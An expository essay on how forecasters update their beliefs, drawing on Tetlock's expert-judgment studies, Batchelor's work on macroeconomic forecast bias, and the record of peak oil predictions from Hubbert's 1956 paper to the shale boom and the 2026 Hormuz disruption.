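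Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster says. For example, things she calls 10% likely should happen about one time in ten. Discrimination measures whether she gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Tetlock's "chimp" is a forecaster who gives each of three options a one-third chance. The chimp has perfect calibration, because exactly one option in three comes true, but no discrimination.

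The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* barely beat random guessing, and simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue beat the experts. When experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts tend to leave out. Caplan has pointed out that Tetlock's test favored random guessing because it asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so the experts couldn't show that they could rule out silly ones.

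Experience and working in one's own specialism made little difference to accuracy. Style of thought mattered most. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. In the scores given by Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the hedgehogs did slightly worse than chance.

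### How far a surprise moved them

An expert can forecast badly and still learn from the result. To test for learning, Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely their own view of a situation was to be right, how probable an outcome was if that view was right, and how probable it was if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident each expert should be in their view once the outcome was known. After the event, he asked the experts again how likely their view was to be right and compared their answers with the calculated ones.

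When a result surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and something happens that was half as likely under her view as under her rival's. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so she should now be 67% sure. A fox who makes 59% of that change ends up 72% sure, and a hedgehog who makes 19% of it ends up 77% sure. The gap widens if similar surprises keep happening.

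| Surprises so far | Prescribed belief | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 72% | 77% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 72% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% | 69% |

The table applies Tetlock's averages to an invented case and assumes that each person moves the same share of the distance every time. On those assumptions, after four surprises the hedgehog is still more than two-thirds sure of a view that she should by now think improbable. She has changed her mind a little each time, but a reader of her articles would hardly notice. So an observer who sees no change in a camp cannot conclude that its members have ignored the evidence, because many of them may have moved too little to change what they write.

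Tetlock also found a reason why the experts started out too confident. Asked how likely an event was, they nearly always gave its probability on the assumption that their own view was right. Take an expert who is 75% sure of her view. If the event is 90% likely under that view and 10% likely under the rival one, she should say

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

An expert who forgets the second term says 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that this habit alone could produce a gap as large as the one Tetlock found, where experts claimed 90% and the events happened 70% of the time. The habit also makes learning harder, because an expert who has never asked what her rival would expect cannot tell whether an event supports his view.

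Tetlock also compared what experts remembered predicting with their original answers, which he had on file. Many claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Foxes did this less. Experts who misremember in this way see no error to learn from, and an interviewer without the original answers would not find one either. This is a reason to prefer dated texts to recollections, including those of people who say they have changed their minds.

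All of these measurements concern individuals, which makes them better evidence about changes of mind than the studies of sects. But Tetlock's experts answered anonymously, so they had no public embarrassment to fear. Someone publicly known for a thesis has more to lose by changing their mind, but also faces critics who will hold a failed prediction against them.

### The defences

When experts' forecasts failed, Tetlock pressed them to explain themselves. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists three of their defences (off on timing, close call and bad luck), and Collins describes others. Any of these defences can be fair, but only under a condition that the forecaster often did not meet.

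| Defence | What the forecaster argues | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Off on timing | It will still happen, only later | The original forecast left room for a late arrival |
| Almost right | It very nearly happened | Rivals get the same credit for their near misses |
| Bad luck | An improbable outcome occurred | The forecaster's improbable outcomes are rare over many forecasts |
| The right mistake | It was better to be safe than sorry | The forecaster presented the figure as a precaution and not as an estimate |
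| Too short a test | The long-term trend will prove the view right | The forecaster named in advance a date by which the trend should show |
| Forecasting is hopeless | Nobody could have known | The forecaster held this opinion before the results came in |

The experts did badly on several of these conditions. Many asked for credit for near misses, but almost none offered it to opponents. People who had thought themselves good forecasters at the start sounded sceptical of all forecasting by the end. An expert whose forecasts made with 90% confidence fail three times in ten can no longer blame bad luck.

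Tetlock tested the defense that a wrong forecast can be the right mistake to make. An official who warns of a war that doesn't come, for example, may have judged correctly that missing a war would be worse than a false alarm. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to make allowances of this kind, but no adjustment closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. The hedgehogs who argued that the long run would prove them right held opposing ideologies and expected different long-term trends, so at most a few of them could be right.

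Ehrlich used the first defence after he lost his bet on metals, and Ellsaesser used a version of the third to discount Hansen's win.

A forecaster can also avoid needing a defence by wording a prediction so that it is hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that "all else equal" protects any prediction, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

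### Boomsters and doomsters

Tetlock also placed his experts on a scale from "doomster" to "boomster" by how optimistic they were about human potential, which is roughly what divided Ehrlich from Simon. According to Overcoming Bias, an expert's place on this scale had a weak but statistically significant link with accuracy, while left-right politics had no significant link. On scales like these, moderates generally did somewhat better than people at either end.

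Thinking style predicted accuracy better than optimism or pessimism did, so the results don't justify dismissing a forecaster merely for being gloomy or cheerful. They do suggest caution about the best-known names on both sides, because more famous experts tended to do worse. CXO Advisory's summary suggests this is because the media prefer decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs to foxes who equivocate. If that holds in the disputes over population or oil, a study of each camp's celebrities will make both camps look slower to learn than they are.

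The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone outside a dispute could therefore do well by averaging confident people's forecasts, as long as the sample includes both sides, since averaging a single camp would not remove the errors its members share.

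Tetlock tried to make experts more open-minded by having some of them think through detailed scenarios, but this did more harm than good. They considered, for example, which combinations of election results, referendum results and economic downturns might lead Canada to break up. People who imagine many routes to an event tend to find each of them plausible. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, as they must, but to an average of 1.58 for the detailed branches. The foxes' total was the highest, at 2.09. Even after the foxes cut their numbers back to add up to 1, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs became no more open-minded.

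### Economists who are always a little high or a little low

Tetlock asked his experts about many different events, so his data can't easily show whether someone leans the same way on the same question for years. Forecasts of economic growth can, because banks, business associations and research institutes publish a new estimate every month, and statisticians later announce the official figure.

Batchelor (2007), in *Forecaster Behaviour and Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used monthly forecasts for the seven large economies of the G7, covering growth and inflation in the years 1991 to 2004. The forecasts for each year began 24 months before its end. To test for a persistent lean, he split each error into parts:

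error = average error + forecaster effect + year effect + remainder

The year effect accounts for shocks that surprised all the forecasters, such as a recession. The forecaster effect measures what persists for one institution from year to year. If no institution leans toward optimism or pessimism, the forecaster effects should all be about equal.

In forecasts of growth made a year ahead, differences in optimism between institutions were statistically significant in six of the seven countries and fell just short in France. Institutions that started out optimistic about one year also tended to start out optimistic about the others. In the United States, the differences were still significant three months before the end of the year, when forecasters had seen nearly all the relevant data and one another's figures. They disappeared only in the final month.

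But the optimists and the pessimists were about equally accurate. When Batchelor ran the same test on the size of the errors, ignoring their direction, he found no significant differences in the growth forecasts for any country. Growth varies so much from year to year that each side is sometimes closer to the actual figure. A bank that always forecasts a little high therefore never builds up a record of failure clear enough to force it to stop.

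Batchelor's explanation is commercial. A forecaster sells a number, and the only way to make a number stand out is to make it high or low, so firms cultivate a reputation as optimists or pessimists. He describes the incentives by supposing that a forecaster tries to maximise

−(expected squared error) + a × (change from own last forecast)² + b × (distance from last average forecast)²

A negative *a* means that a firm finds it embarrassing to revise a forecast, and a positive *b* means that it benefits from standing apart from the crowd. Suppose a firm forecast 3% growth last month and its best estimate is now 2%. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is zero, it does best to publish about 2.3%. The firm looks stubborn because it has moved only two-thirds of the way to its own estimate. The hedgehogs' failing was different, since they told Tetlock in a survey that their beliefs had hardly moved, whereas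 the firm has changed its belief but published only part of the change.

Batchelor also found a whole profession that kept missing in the same direction but was probably behaving sensibly. In Italy the first average forecast of growth was too high for 11 of the 15 years he charted, and forecasts made two years ahead were too high by an average of 1.24 percentage points. Germany and France showed the same pattern. Long-run growth had fallen in all three countries, and nobody could tell at once whether a bad year was temporary or part of the decline. The best method in such conditions is to move the estimate of the trend by a fixed fraction of each year's surprise, which Batchelor put at 0.2 for Italy. After a lasting one-point fall in the true trend, a forecaster using that fraction is still half a point too high after three years and a third of a point too high after five.

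A run of errors in one direction is therefore weak evidence that people are refusing to learn. A better test is whether the errors shrink. The Italian forecasters slowly revised their forecast for each year down towards the actual figure. The biases of individual institutions are harder to excuse, because they all saw the same data and could read the average forecast, but moved towards it too slowly.

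Batchelor's forecasters are organisations, whose staff change, so his results cannot show that any individual failed to update. They do show that an organisation can keep leaning toward optimism or pessimism through years of contrary advice when this does not make its forecasts less accurate. Batchelor suspects that the pressure also applies to individuals. He remarks that someone who writes a book about an imminent collapse must keep making pessimistic statements for some years to protect "credibility, speaking fees and book sales".

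## Peak oil forecasts, 1956 to 2008

Unlike economic forecasters, who can check their work against an official growth figure every year, the two camps in the oil dispute got little feedback. Someone who predicts when world oil output will start to fall may wait decades for a result, and then a few more years before anyone can tell a lasting decline from a temporary dip. But the pessimists had a formula for turning a few production figures into a date, something Ehrlich lacked when he predicted famine.

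### Hubbert's curve

The formula grew out of the work of M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who spoke to American oil engineers in Texas in March 1956. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert 1956) began with two facts about any finite resource. Yearly production starts at zero and must return to zero, and the area under a graph of production against time is the total amount ever extracted. Anyone who knows that total can subtract past production to find how much is left to extract.

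Hubbert assumed that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels in total, of which companies had already produced slightly more than 50 billion. Production was still rising, but he reasoned that it would peak soon because old fields decline slowly and would produce most of the remaining oil during that decline. He put the peak at about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels to the total, as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, delayed his estimate only to about 1970. For the world, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak at about 2000.

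Hubbert drew these curves by hand, as Deming (2023) points out in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. He and his followers later used the logistic equation, which biologists apply to a population that grows until it runs out of room. Let P be production in one year, Q all the oil produced so far, and U the total that people will ever produce. Then

P = a × Q × (1 − Q/U)

At first Q is tiny compared with U, the bracket is close to 1, and production grows by a steady percentage, a, each year. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero and production falls with it. The result is a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve. Dividing both sides by Q gives

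P/Q = a(1 − Q/U)

On a graph of P/Q against Q, this is a straight line sloping downwards. The Oil & Gas Journal article *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* explains that the line meets the vertical axis at a and the horizontal axis at U, and that production peaks when Q reaches half of U. The peak comes at that point because P is proportional to the oil already produced times the oil still to come, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

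The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes applied this to the world. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, his points for 1983 to 2005 lay on a line that reached zero at 2 trillion barrels, so he expected the peak at 1 trillion. The method is attractive because it needs no survey of what lies underground. But the points before 1983 did not form a line, and P/Q falls over time whether or not a limit is near. If the world produced 25 billion barrels every year forever, P/Q would be 5% when Q was 500 billion and 2.5% when Q was 1,000 billion. A line through those two points would reach zero at 1,500 billion, which looks like a limit although there isn't one. The points in between would fall below the line, but a forecaster with scattered data could easily miss that.

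### The American peak

US production peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and fell for the next 38 years. The peak made Hubbert famous, but its date matched the forecast he had based on the larger of two totals for recoverable oil, not the one based on his own estimate. He had expected a peak of about 3 billion barrels a year, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, and IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* puts the real peak nearly 20% above his forecast. The blog Economics from the Top Down gives an error of about 30%, but its author later acknowledged comparing a forecast for 48 states with production from all 50. By 2000 the country was producing 2.3 times as much as Hubbert's symmetrical curve predicted. Hubbert's errors all came from underestimating how much oil Americans would extract.

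The officials who disputed Hubbert's forecast did worse. In the 1960s Vincent McKelvey and others at the US Geological Survey put the American total at between 650 billion and 1,000 billion barrels, according to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. Totals that large implied that production would keep rising for decades. By the mid-1990s the Survey's estimate was 250 billion, according to Adelman and Lynch's *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism* (1997). The optimists at the Survey had moved most of the way to Hubbert's number, but it took them thirty years, and the early and late figures may not cover quite the same kinds of oil.

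Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague Michael Lynch questioned whether American production fell because the oil was running out, as Hubbert had argued, or because cheaper foreign oil had become freely available. Hirsch (2005) offered a test in *The Inevitable Peaking of World Oil Production*. Oil prices roughly tripled in 1973–74 and doubled again in 1979–80, and drilling technology improved greatly over the next two decades, yet production in the 48 contiguous states still trended downwards. Lynch had already noted that this production was falling by more than 3% a year before 1980 and grew slightly from 1980 to 1985. High prices halted the decline for a few years but did not return production to its peak, which fits Hubbert's explanation better than his critics'.

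Hubbert's own paper included an example that showed a limit of his method. Oil production in Illinois had risen and fallen once when prospectors relied on rocks they could see at the surface. Explorers began using the seismograph in 1937, and by 1940 production had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third. Deming argues that this undermined the theory from the start, because a forecaster who fits one curve can never know that a new technique won't begin another. Deming is right about this uncertainty, but forecasters also couldn't know that another curve was coming, and the United States as a whole did not get one until shale oil arrived after 2008.

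### Raising the total from 1,800 billion barrels to 3,000 billion

In March 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two geologists who had each spent about forty years in the oil industry, revived Hubbert's argument in a *Scientific American* article, "The End of Cheap Oil". They distrusted official reserve figures because six OPEC members had raised their stated reserves by between 42% and 197% in the late 1980s without major discoveries, when larger reserves entitled them to export more. Campbell and Laherrère also counted each upward revision in the year the field was first found, which put the peak of discoveries in the 1960s.

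Campbell and Laherrère calculated that the world had produced about 800 billion barrels by the end of 1997, was using 23.6 billion a year and could recover about 1,000 billion more. That makes U 1,800 billion. P/Q is 23.6/800, or 2.95%, and 1 − Q/U is 1 − 800/1,800, or 0.556, so a is 5.3%. At the 1997 rate of use, the world would reach the halfway point of 900 billion barrels early in 2002. They allowed for some delay if high prices held back demand, and predicted that the decline would begin before 2010.

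Now let U be 3,000 billion. The halfway point moves to 1,500 billion, which is 700 billion barrels away, or nearly thirty years at the 1997 rate. Production would not stay at that rate, however, because on this curve it has much further to climb. The exact waiting time is

years to peak = ln((U − Q)/Q) / a

| Total, U (billion barrels) | a | Peak production (billion barrels a year) | Years from end of 1997 | Peak |
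|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 5.3% | 23.9 | 4 | 2002 |
| 2,350 | 4.5% | 26.3 | 15 | 2012 |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 30.2 | 25 | 2023 |

The same production history therefore gives a peak in four years or in twenty-five, depending on the total amount of recoverable oil, which nobody can measure. *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, published in 2000 by the physicist Albert Bartlett, reaches a similar result with a different bell curve. He found that each extra billion barrels delays the peak by about five and a half days, so an extra trillion delays it by about fifteen years.

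This arithmetic reassured pessimists. Campbell and Laherrère wrote that an error of a few hundred billion barrels would not shift their prediction much, which is true on a scale of centuries. In the table's middle row, though, an extra 550 billion barrels delays the peak by ten years. That hardly affects the core thesis that production must peak, but it is enough to make a forecast of a specific date wrong.

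### Adelman and Lynch's objection

Adelman and Lynch thought the pessimists were wrong to treat U as a fixed quantity. They argued that the total depends on how much people will learn about finding and extracting oil, and on how much oil will be profitable to extract. To know it, a forecaster would have to "first predict future earth science and technology", which is impossible.

The total of recoverable oil grows after a company develops a field, because the company invests again to recover a larger share of the oil, finds other reservoirs nearby as it learns the local geology, and connects small deposits that become profitable once pipelines are close. BP found the Forties field in the North Sea in 1970 and estimated it at 1.8 billion barrels. By 1995 the Forties system had produced 3.6 billion barrels and had 2.8 billion left. Much of the gain came from neighbouring fields rather than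 Forties itself, but a forecaster working from the 1970 figure would have missed all of it.

The record up to 1997 supported Adelman and Lynch. In 1986 Petroconsultants, the Geneva firm whose data Campbell and Laherrère later used, warned that production outside OPEC was about to enter an "unstoppable" decline, except in the Soviet Union. Ten years later it was 15% higher, but Soviet production had collapsed. Adelman and Lynch also criticised optimists, listing a 1991 forecast by Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), Daniel Yergin's firm, among those that had been much too low.

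They called resource limits "a phantom", a claim that no evidence could refute, but they also said that knowledge might not outrun depletion forever. They named two signs that depletion was gaining on knowledge: a rise in the cost of developing new reserves, or in the price of oil still in the ground. Few people on either side of these disputes said what evidence would count against their own view.

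The pessimists replied that most of the growth came from reporting practices. Bentley and Smith argue in *World Oil Production Peak* that companies report cautious figures at first and raise them later, so the field looks larger though only the reporting has changed. Campbell and Laherrère had studied Petroconsultants' confidential database, which should have settled the question, while most of their critics had not. But Lynch reported in *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003) that the database's new owner, IHS Energy, disagreed with them. IHS expected more than 2.2 trillion barrels still to come, twice Campbell and Laherrère's figure, and a total above 3 trillion (bottom row of the table).

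Lynch also found that in 30 of 57 countries, discoveries already exceeded the totals the two geologists had estimated in 1997. Campbell's world total had risen from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. That increase of 375 billion barrels moves the halfway point by 188 billion, or eight years of production at the 1997 rate. In thirteen years, Campbell had therefore moved his forecast peak about eight years later. He was responding to evidence, but he treated each new total as final.

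### The predicted dates

Hirsch and Bentley and Smith collected most of the forecasts below. The 2006 date comes from *The debate over Hubberts Peak*.

| Forecaster | Made in | World peak | Assumed total (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1956 | About 2000 | 1,250 |
| Hubbert | 1977 | 1995 | 2,000 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1995 | 2005 | 1,800 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | Before 2010 | 1,800 |
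| Campbell | 1999 | Around 2010 | 2,000 |
| Campbell | 2003 | Around 2010 | – |
| Laherrère | 2003 | 2010–2020 | – |
| R. Duncan | 2000 | 2006 | – |
| Deffeyes | 2001 | 2003–2008 | – |
| Matthew Simmons, investment banker | 2003 | 2007–2009 | – |
| A. M. S. Bakhtiari, Iranian oil executive | 2004 | 2006–2007 | – |
| Shell | 1979 | Plateau within 25 years | – |
| Shell | 2003 | 2025 or later | – |
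| International Energy Agency | 1998 | 2014 | 2,300 |
| International Energy Agency | 2000 | Beyond 2020 | 3,345 |
| US Energy Information Administration | 2000 | 2016 or 2037 | 3,003 |
| CERA | 2004 | After 2020 | – |

Deffeyes made the most precise forecast, 24 November 2005. Hubbert's second forecast put the peak earlier than his first, even though he had raised his estimate of total recoverable oil by 60%, presumably because the world was burning oil much faster than he had assumed in 1956.

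Reason's *Are We Out of Gas Yet?* reports that Lynch liked to say Campbell had been predicting a peak three to four years away for 15 years. The dates in the table do not support this. Campbell's peak was ten years away in 1995, about eleven in 1999 and about seven in 2003, so after 1999 he let the date get closer. Laherrère did revise his date, by as much as a decade, and so did the optimists. The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, moved its peak from 2014 to beyond 2020 in two years, and Shell moved its peak by about twenty years between 1979 and 2003.

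PFC Energy, a consultancy, forecast that oil production would peak between 2010 and 2015, after its staff had debated whether to side with pessimists whose earlier forecasts had been wrong. A PFC director quoted in Resilience's *Dire Prophecy* compared Campbell's reputation to that of the boy who cried wolf, but said his current predictions were closer to being accurate than ever.

Hirsch, who had managed energy research for the US government and for oil companies, avoided choosing a date for the peak. He argued that replacing oil on the necessary scale would take twenty years, and that starting too early would waste a modest amount of money while starting too late would be ruinous. Tetlock's experts often claimed after a failed forecast that they had made the right mistake. Hirsch made that argument in advance, as a precaution, so a late peak would not count against it, but a cheap substitute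 that companies could introduce quickly would.

### The dispute in 2008

By the end of 1998 oil had fallen to $10 a barrel, and Laherrère (2008) recalled in *Revisiting “The End of Cheap Oil”* that people thought he and Campbell were crazy to have announced the end of cheap oil. Ten years after their article, the price had passed $100, and it kept rising into the summer of 2008. World production had stayed at about 85 million barrels a day for two years, so Duncan's forecast of a peak at about that level in 2006 looked remarkably accurate. In *Peak oil*, submitted in January 2008, Bardi (2009) noted that some analysts believed production had already peaked in 2005 or 2006.

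Campbell (2008), in *Looking back 10 years*, thought events had confirmed the article, pointing out that it had correctly predicted peaks in British and Norwegian production around the turn of the century. He was right about those peaks, although in 1991 he had expected British production to fall by 10% a year and it had stayed level until 1999. He treated soaring prices as a sign that supply could not keep up with demand, and added that the world peak would not be evident until some years after it happened. Laherrère was more critical. He wrote that the article's main weakness was that it covered only conventional oil, which flows easily from wells, when any liquid that burns can meet demand. Most of the article's later problems came from this omission.

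The optimists had done badly on price. In 2005 Yergin had expected more than a decade of plentiful oil, and by early 2008 Adelman and Lynch's second sign had surely turned against them, since an owner could sell oil in the ground for ten times its 1998 price. Lynch had also advised oil companies in 2003 against buying up reserves in the hope of higher prices, and those that ignored him did well. Yet Laherrère reported that CERA and ExxonMobil were now denying that a peak would come before 2030. That is consistent with CERA's earlier forecast of "after 2020", but it shows no movement towards the pessimists while the evidence was shifting in the pessimists' favour.

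The official forecasters had done much better on quantity. In the late 1990s the US Energy Information Administration expected demand to grow by 60%, to about 40 billion barrels a year in 2020. Steady growth on that path implies about 31 billion barrels a year by 2008, which matches the actual rate of 85 million barrels a day. The peak dates the agencies had forecast were all still in the future, so they could not yet have been proved wrong.

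Suppose that two years of flat production at soaring prices had a 60% chance if production was near its peak and a 20% chance otherwise, since a surge in demand or a decade of low investment could produce the same thing. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so an undecided reader at 50% should have moved to 75% for the pessimists. The supply of liquid fuels kept growing, as Bardi (2018) conceded in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, but moving to 75% in 2008 was still reasonable given what people knew.

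At the time, Bardi sorted reactions to peak oil into four stages: people have never heard of it, then think it wrong, then think it right but irrelevant, and finally claim they had said it all along. In this scheme, critics are people who have not yet reached the third stage, and there is no place for someone who examines the idea, rejects it and turns out to be right.

The peak oil camp was growing quickly. By early 2008, the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, which Campbell had founded, had more than thirty national branches. Laherrère wrote that he and Campbell wondered at each annual conference when the association itself would peak.

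## Peak oil after the shale boom, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 American wells produced about 5 million barrels of oil a day, roughly half as much as in 1970. Drilling companies then began combining two techniques to reach the oil in shale and other rock so dense that oil hardly flows through it. They drill down to the layer and then sideways along it, and pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. Output from these wells falls quickly, so a company has to keep drilling new ones to keep its production steady.

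Jeffrey Brown, a defender of peak oil, gave the 2012 figures below in a comment on Econbrowser in April 2013. The later figures come from *Record High February World Oil Production*, a 2026 post by Ovi on the website Peak Oil Barrel. Both sets of figures cover crude oil and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas.

| Million barrels a day | 2012 average | February 2026 | Change |
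|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.5 | 13.7 | +7.2 |
| Rest of the world | 69.0 | 73.0 | +4.0 |
| World | 75.5 | 86.7 | +11.2 |

The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of the increase. Production elsewhere grew by only 6% in more than thirteen years, which gives the pessimists some support, although OPEC countries held back output for part of that time.

Brown had expected the American recovery to fall short of 9 million barrels a day, the level an earlier recovery reached in 1985. US output passed that level in late 2014 and beat the 1970 record in 2018. In 2013 the economist James Hamilton, who writes Econbrowser, said he had heard nobody suggest that Texas would ever get close to its 1970 output again, but the state passed it within five years.

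An undecided reader who moved to 75% for the pessimists in 2008, on the reasoning in the previous section, should now be much less confident in them. World output in February 2026 was about 18% above its 2005 average. If this had a 2% chance of happening if the world was near its peak in 2008, and a 60% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1/30, so odds of 3 to 1 become 1 to 10, or about 9%. The evidence counts much less against the core thesis, that geology will one day force output down, because people could hold it without believing that the peak was close in 2008.

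### The record and the blockade

World oil production reached a record 86.66 million barrels a day in February 2026, more than 2 million above the November 2018 peak, which had stood as the record until 2025. War then broke out between the United States and Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, closed to most tankers. Ovi used projections from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) to put the low point at 73.7 million barrels a day in May, 15% below February's level. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which also counts other liquid fuels, put April's supply 12.8 million barrels a day below February's, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*.

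This fall was far steeper than any peak oil forecaster had predicted, but it is almost no evidence about geology. Gulf producers shut their wells because tankers couldn't leave, and Iran's ability to close a strait doesn't depend on whether the world has 1,800 billion recoverable barrels or 3,000 billion. The fall was therefore equally likely under either camp's view (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives neither camp a reason to change its beliefs.

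The war has also kept oil in the ground. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. That is about 32 days of world output at the February rate, so by Hubbert's arithmetic the war has delayed the halfway point of extraction by about a month.

We may learn more from the recovery than from the fall. In August the IEA expected world supply to return to above 110 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. Before the war it had forecast 108.6 million for 2026, according to Shafaq News' *Global oil demand to rise 850 kb/d in 2026*. The EIA's June projections imply a new record for crude and condensate in December 2027. Both agencies have given dates and figures, so their forecasts can be checked.

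One forecast has already had a partial test. Between February and April the EIA raised its projection of US output in December 2027 from 13.2 to 14.2 million barrels a day. DC, a regular commenter on Peak Oil Barrel whom others there regard as an optimist, called the new figure "nonsense" because companies weren't bringing in more drilling rigs. By November 2026 the country was producing more than 14 million, close to the projected level more than a year early, according to *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (Blum, 2026).

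### What the pessimists said

Monbiot conceded in July 2012, when US oil output had regained only about 1.5 million barrels a day of what it had lost since 1970. He had read a report by Leonardo Maugeri, a former oil executive and long-time critic of peak oil, who forecast a sharp rise in the world's capacity to produce oil. Monbiot changed his mind because of an opponent's forecast while it could still have proved wrong, which people seldom do.

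The same report led Richard Heinberg, of the Post Carbon Institute, to defend the peak oil camp's record. He conceded that some forecasts of a decline starting in 2005 or 2008 had "proven premature", the same word the New York Times later used for Ehrlich's forecasts, and that peak oil writers should have foreseen that high prices would bring lower-quality oil into production. But he thought they had been more accurate than their opponents about price and supply, and that a decline was inevitable.

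Heinberg also offered a new measure, the energy left over after producing the fuel. Shale oil, tar sands and biofuels take more energy to produce than ordinary crude, so he argued that the energy left over was probably already falling, even if the number of barrels was rising. He was almost certain that this was true of the United States. American crude output has more than doubled since then. If producers used a tenth of each barrel's energy to extract it in 2012, they would now have to use 57% for the energy left over to be no higher. A company that used that much probably could not stay in business.

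Heinberg noticed that peak oil websites were losing readers. In July 2013 the editors of The Oil Drum, the best known of these sites, announced that it would stop publishing. They blamed running costs and a dwindling number of contributors, and did not concede that they had been wrong about peak oil.

Campbell, aged 87, set out his views in a letter that Bardi published in December 2018. He thought "regular conventional oil", which excludes very heavy oil and oil from fracking, had peaked in 2005. He considered the peak of all oil combined "imminent", though its date was uncertain. He added that the long decline afterwards mattered, not the exact date.

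The first claim is partly a redefinition. Campbell could fairly limit it to conventional oil, as his 1998 article had. But he and Laherrère had warned readers about the end of cheap oil, and it makes no difference to motorists what kind of rock their petrol came from. The claim is also hard to check. Campbell complained in the letter that the industry has no clear system for defining types of oil, and Brown had pointed out in 2013 that apparently nobody tracks world crude output by density.

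The second claim seemed right for years. World output had set a record the month before Campbell's letter and stayed below it until 2025. An earlier pause, seven flat years that began in 2005, also ended in a new record. Anyone who waited five years to be sure of a peak, as many pessimists advise, would have been wrong both times.

Bardi wrote that shale had delayed the peak by a few years and that "the real thing" was now approaching. He expected that people would probably not recognise or discuss it when it came. If so, a lack of discussion would not be evidence against him, though production figures would still show whether he was right.

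Antonio Turiel, a physicist at Spain's CSIC research institute, gave a date. In DW's *Peak oil* (2025), published that December, he said the peak would come "most probably by 2027, in any case before 2030". The best drilling sites in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico were used up, he argued, and the world had recently been discovering only a twelfth as much oil as it burned. He expected output to fall by about 5% a year soon afterwards and by half in 20 years. (A steady 5% would remove 64%, so he presumably expects the decline to slow.)

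Turiel's forecast is more useful than Campbell's because it names both a time and a rate. But he added that the peak could come even sooner "if some undesirable geopolitical problems unfold", and two months later they did. If output never again exceeds its February 2026 level, he will have named the date correctly, but the war may have caused the peak.

At Peak Oil Barrel, "peak" now means the highest month so far, and that month keeps changing. In April 2026 Ovi's *December World Oil Production Slides* called September 2025 "the new current World Peak Oil". By June Ovi had data showing that February 2026 was higher. He has been open about these changes, and in April he said that he expected September's record to last only until late 2027. Any series that is still growing has a highest month so far, whereas Hubbert meant a lasting turning point.

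### The people who prepared

Most people who believed in an imminent peak never published a forecast. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, then a doctoral student in American studies, began surveying them in 2011. His book *Peak Oil*, which Kaminski (2017) reviewed for Resilience, also draws on interviews, online forums and a peak oil conference he had attended in Denver. He estimated that the movement had hundreds of thousands of American followers and lasted from 2004 to 2011.

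He found his respondents through two blogs, whose authors posted links to a survey. James Howard Kunstler, whose 2005 book *The Long Emergency* predicted a collapse, wrote one, and Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who called herself "Peak Shrink", wrote the other. Between 75% and 80% of respondents were men and about 90% were white. They tended to be educated, middle-aged and politically liberal.

Nearly 75% of respondents had stockpiled goods, 53% had cut down on driving, 32% had bought a more fuel-efficient car and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing. Readers of these two blogs were probably more alarmed than other followers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole movement. Still, many people made sacrifices because of the forecast, whereas Tetlock's experts risked only their scores.

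The results Kaminski reports record what committed readers thought as the movement was ending, but they don't measure whether anyone's beliefs had changed. Schneider-Mayerson found that many had stopped mentioning peak oil to friends, family and colleagues, who mocked them as "survival nuts" or "kooks". People who had kept quiet about their belief could also drop it without explaining themselves to anyone, which may be one reason why accounts by ordinary members who changed their minds are scarce.

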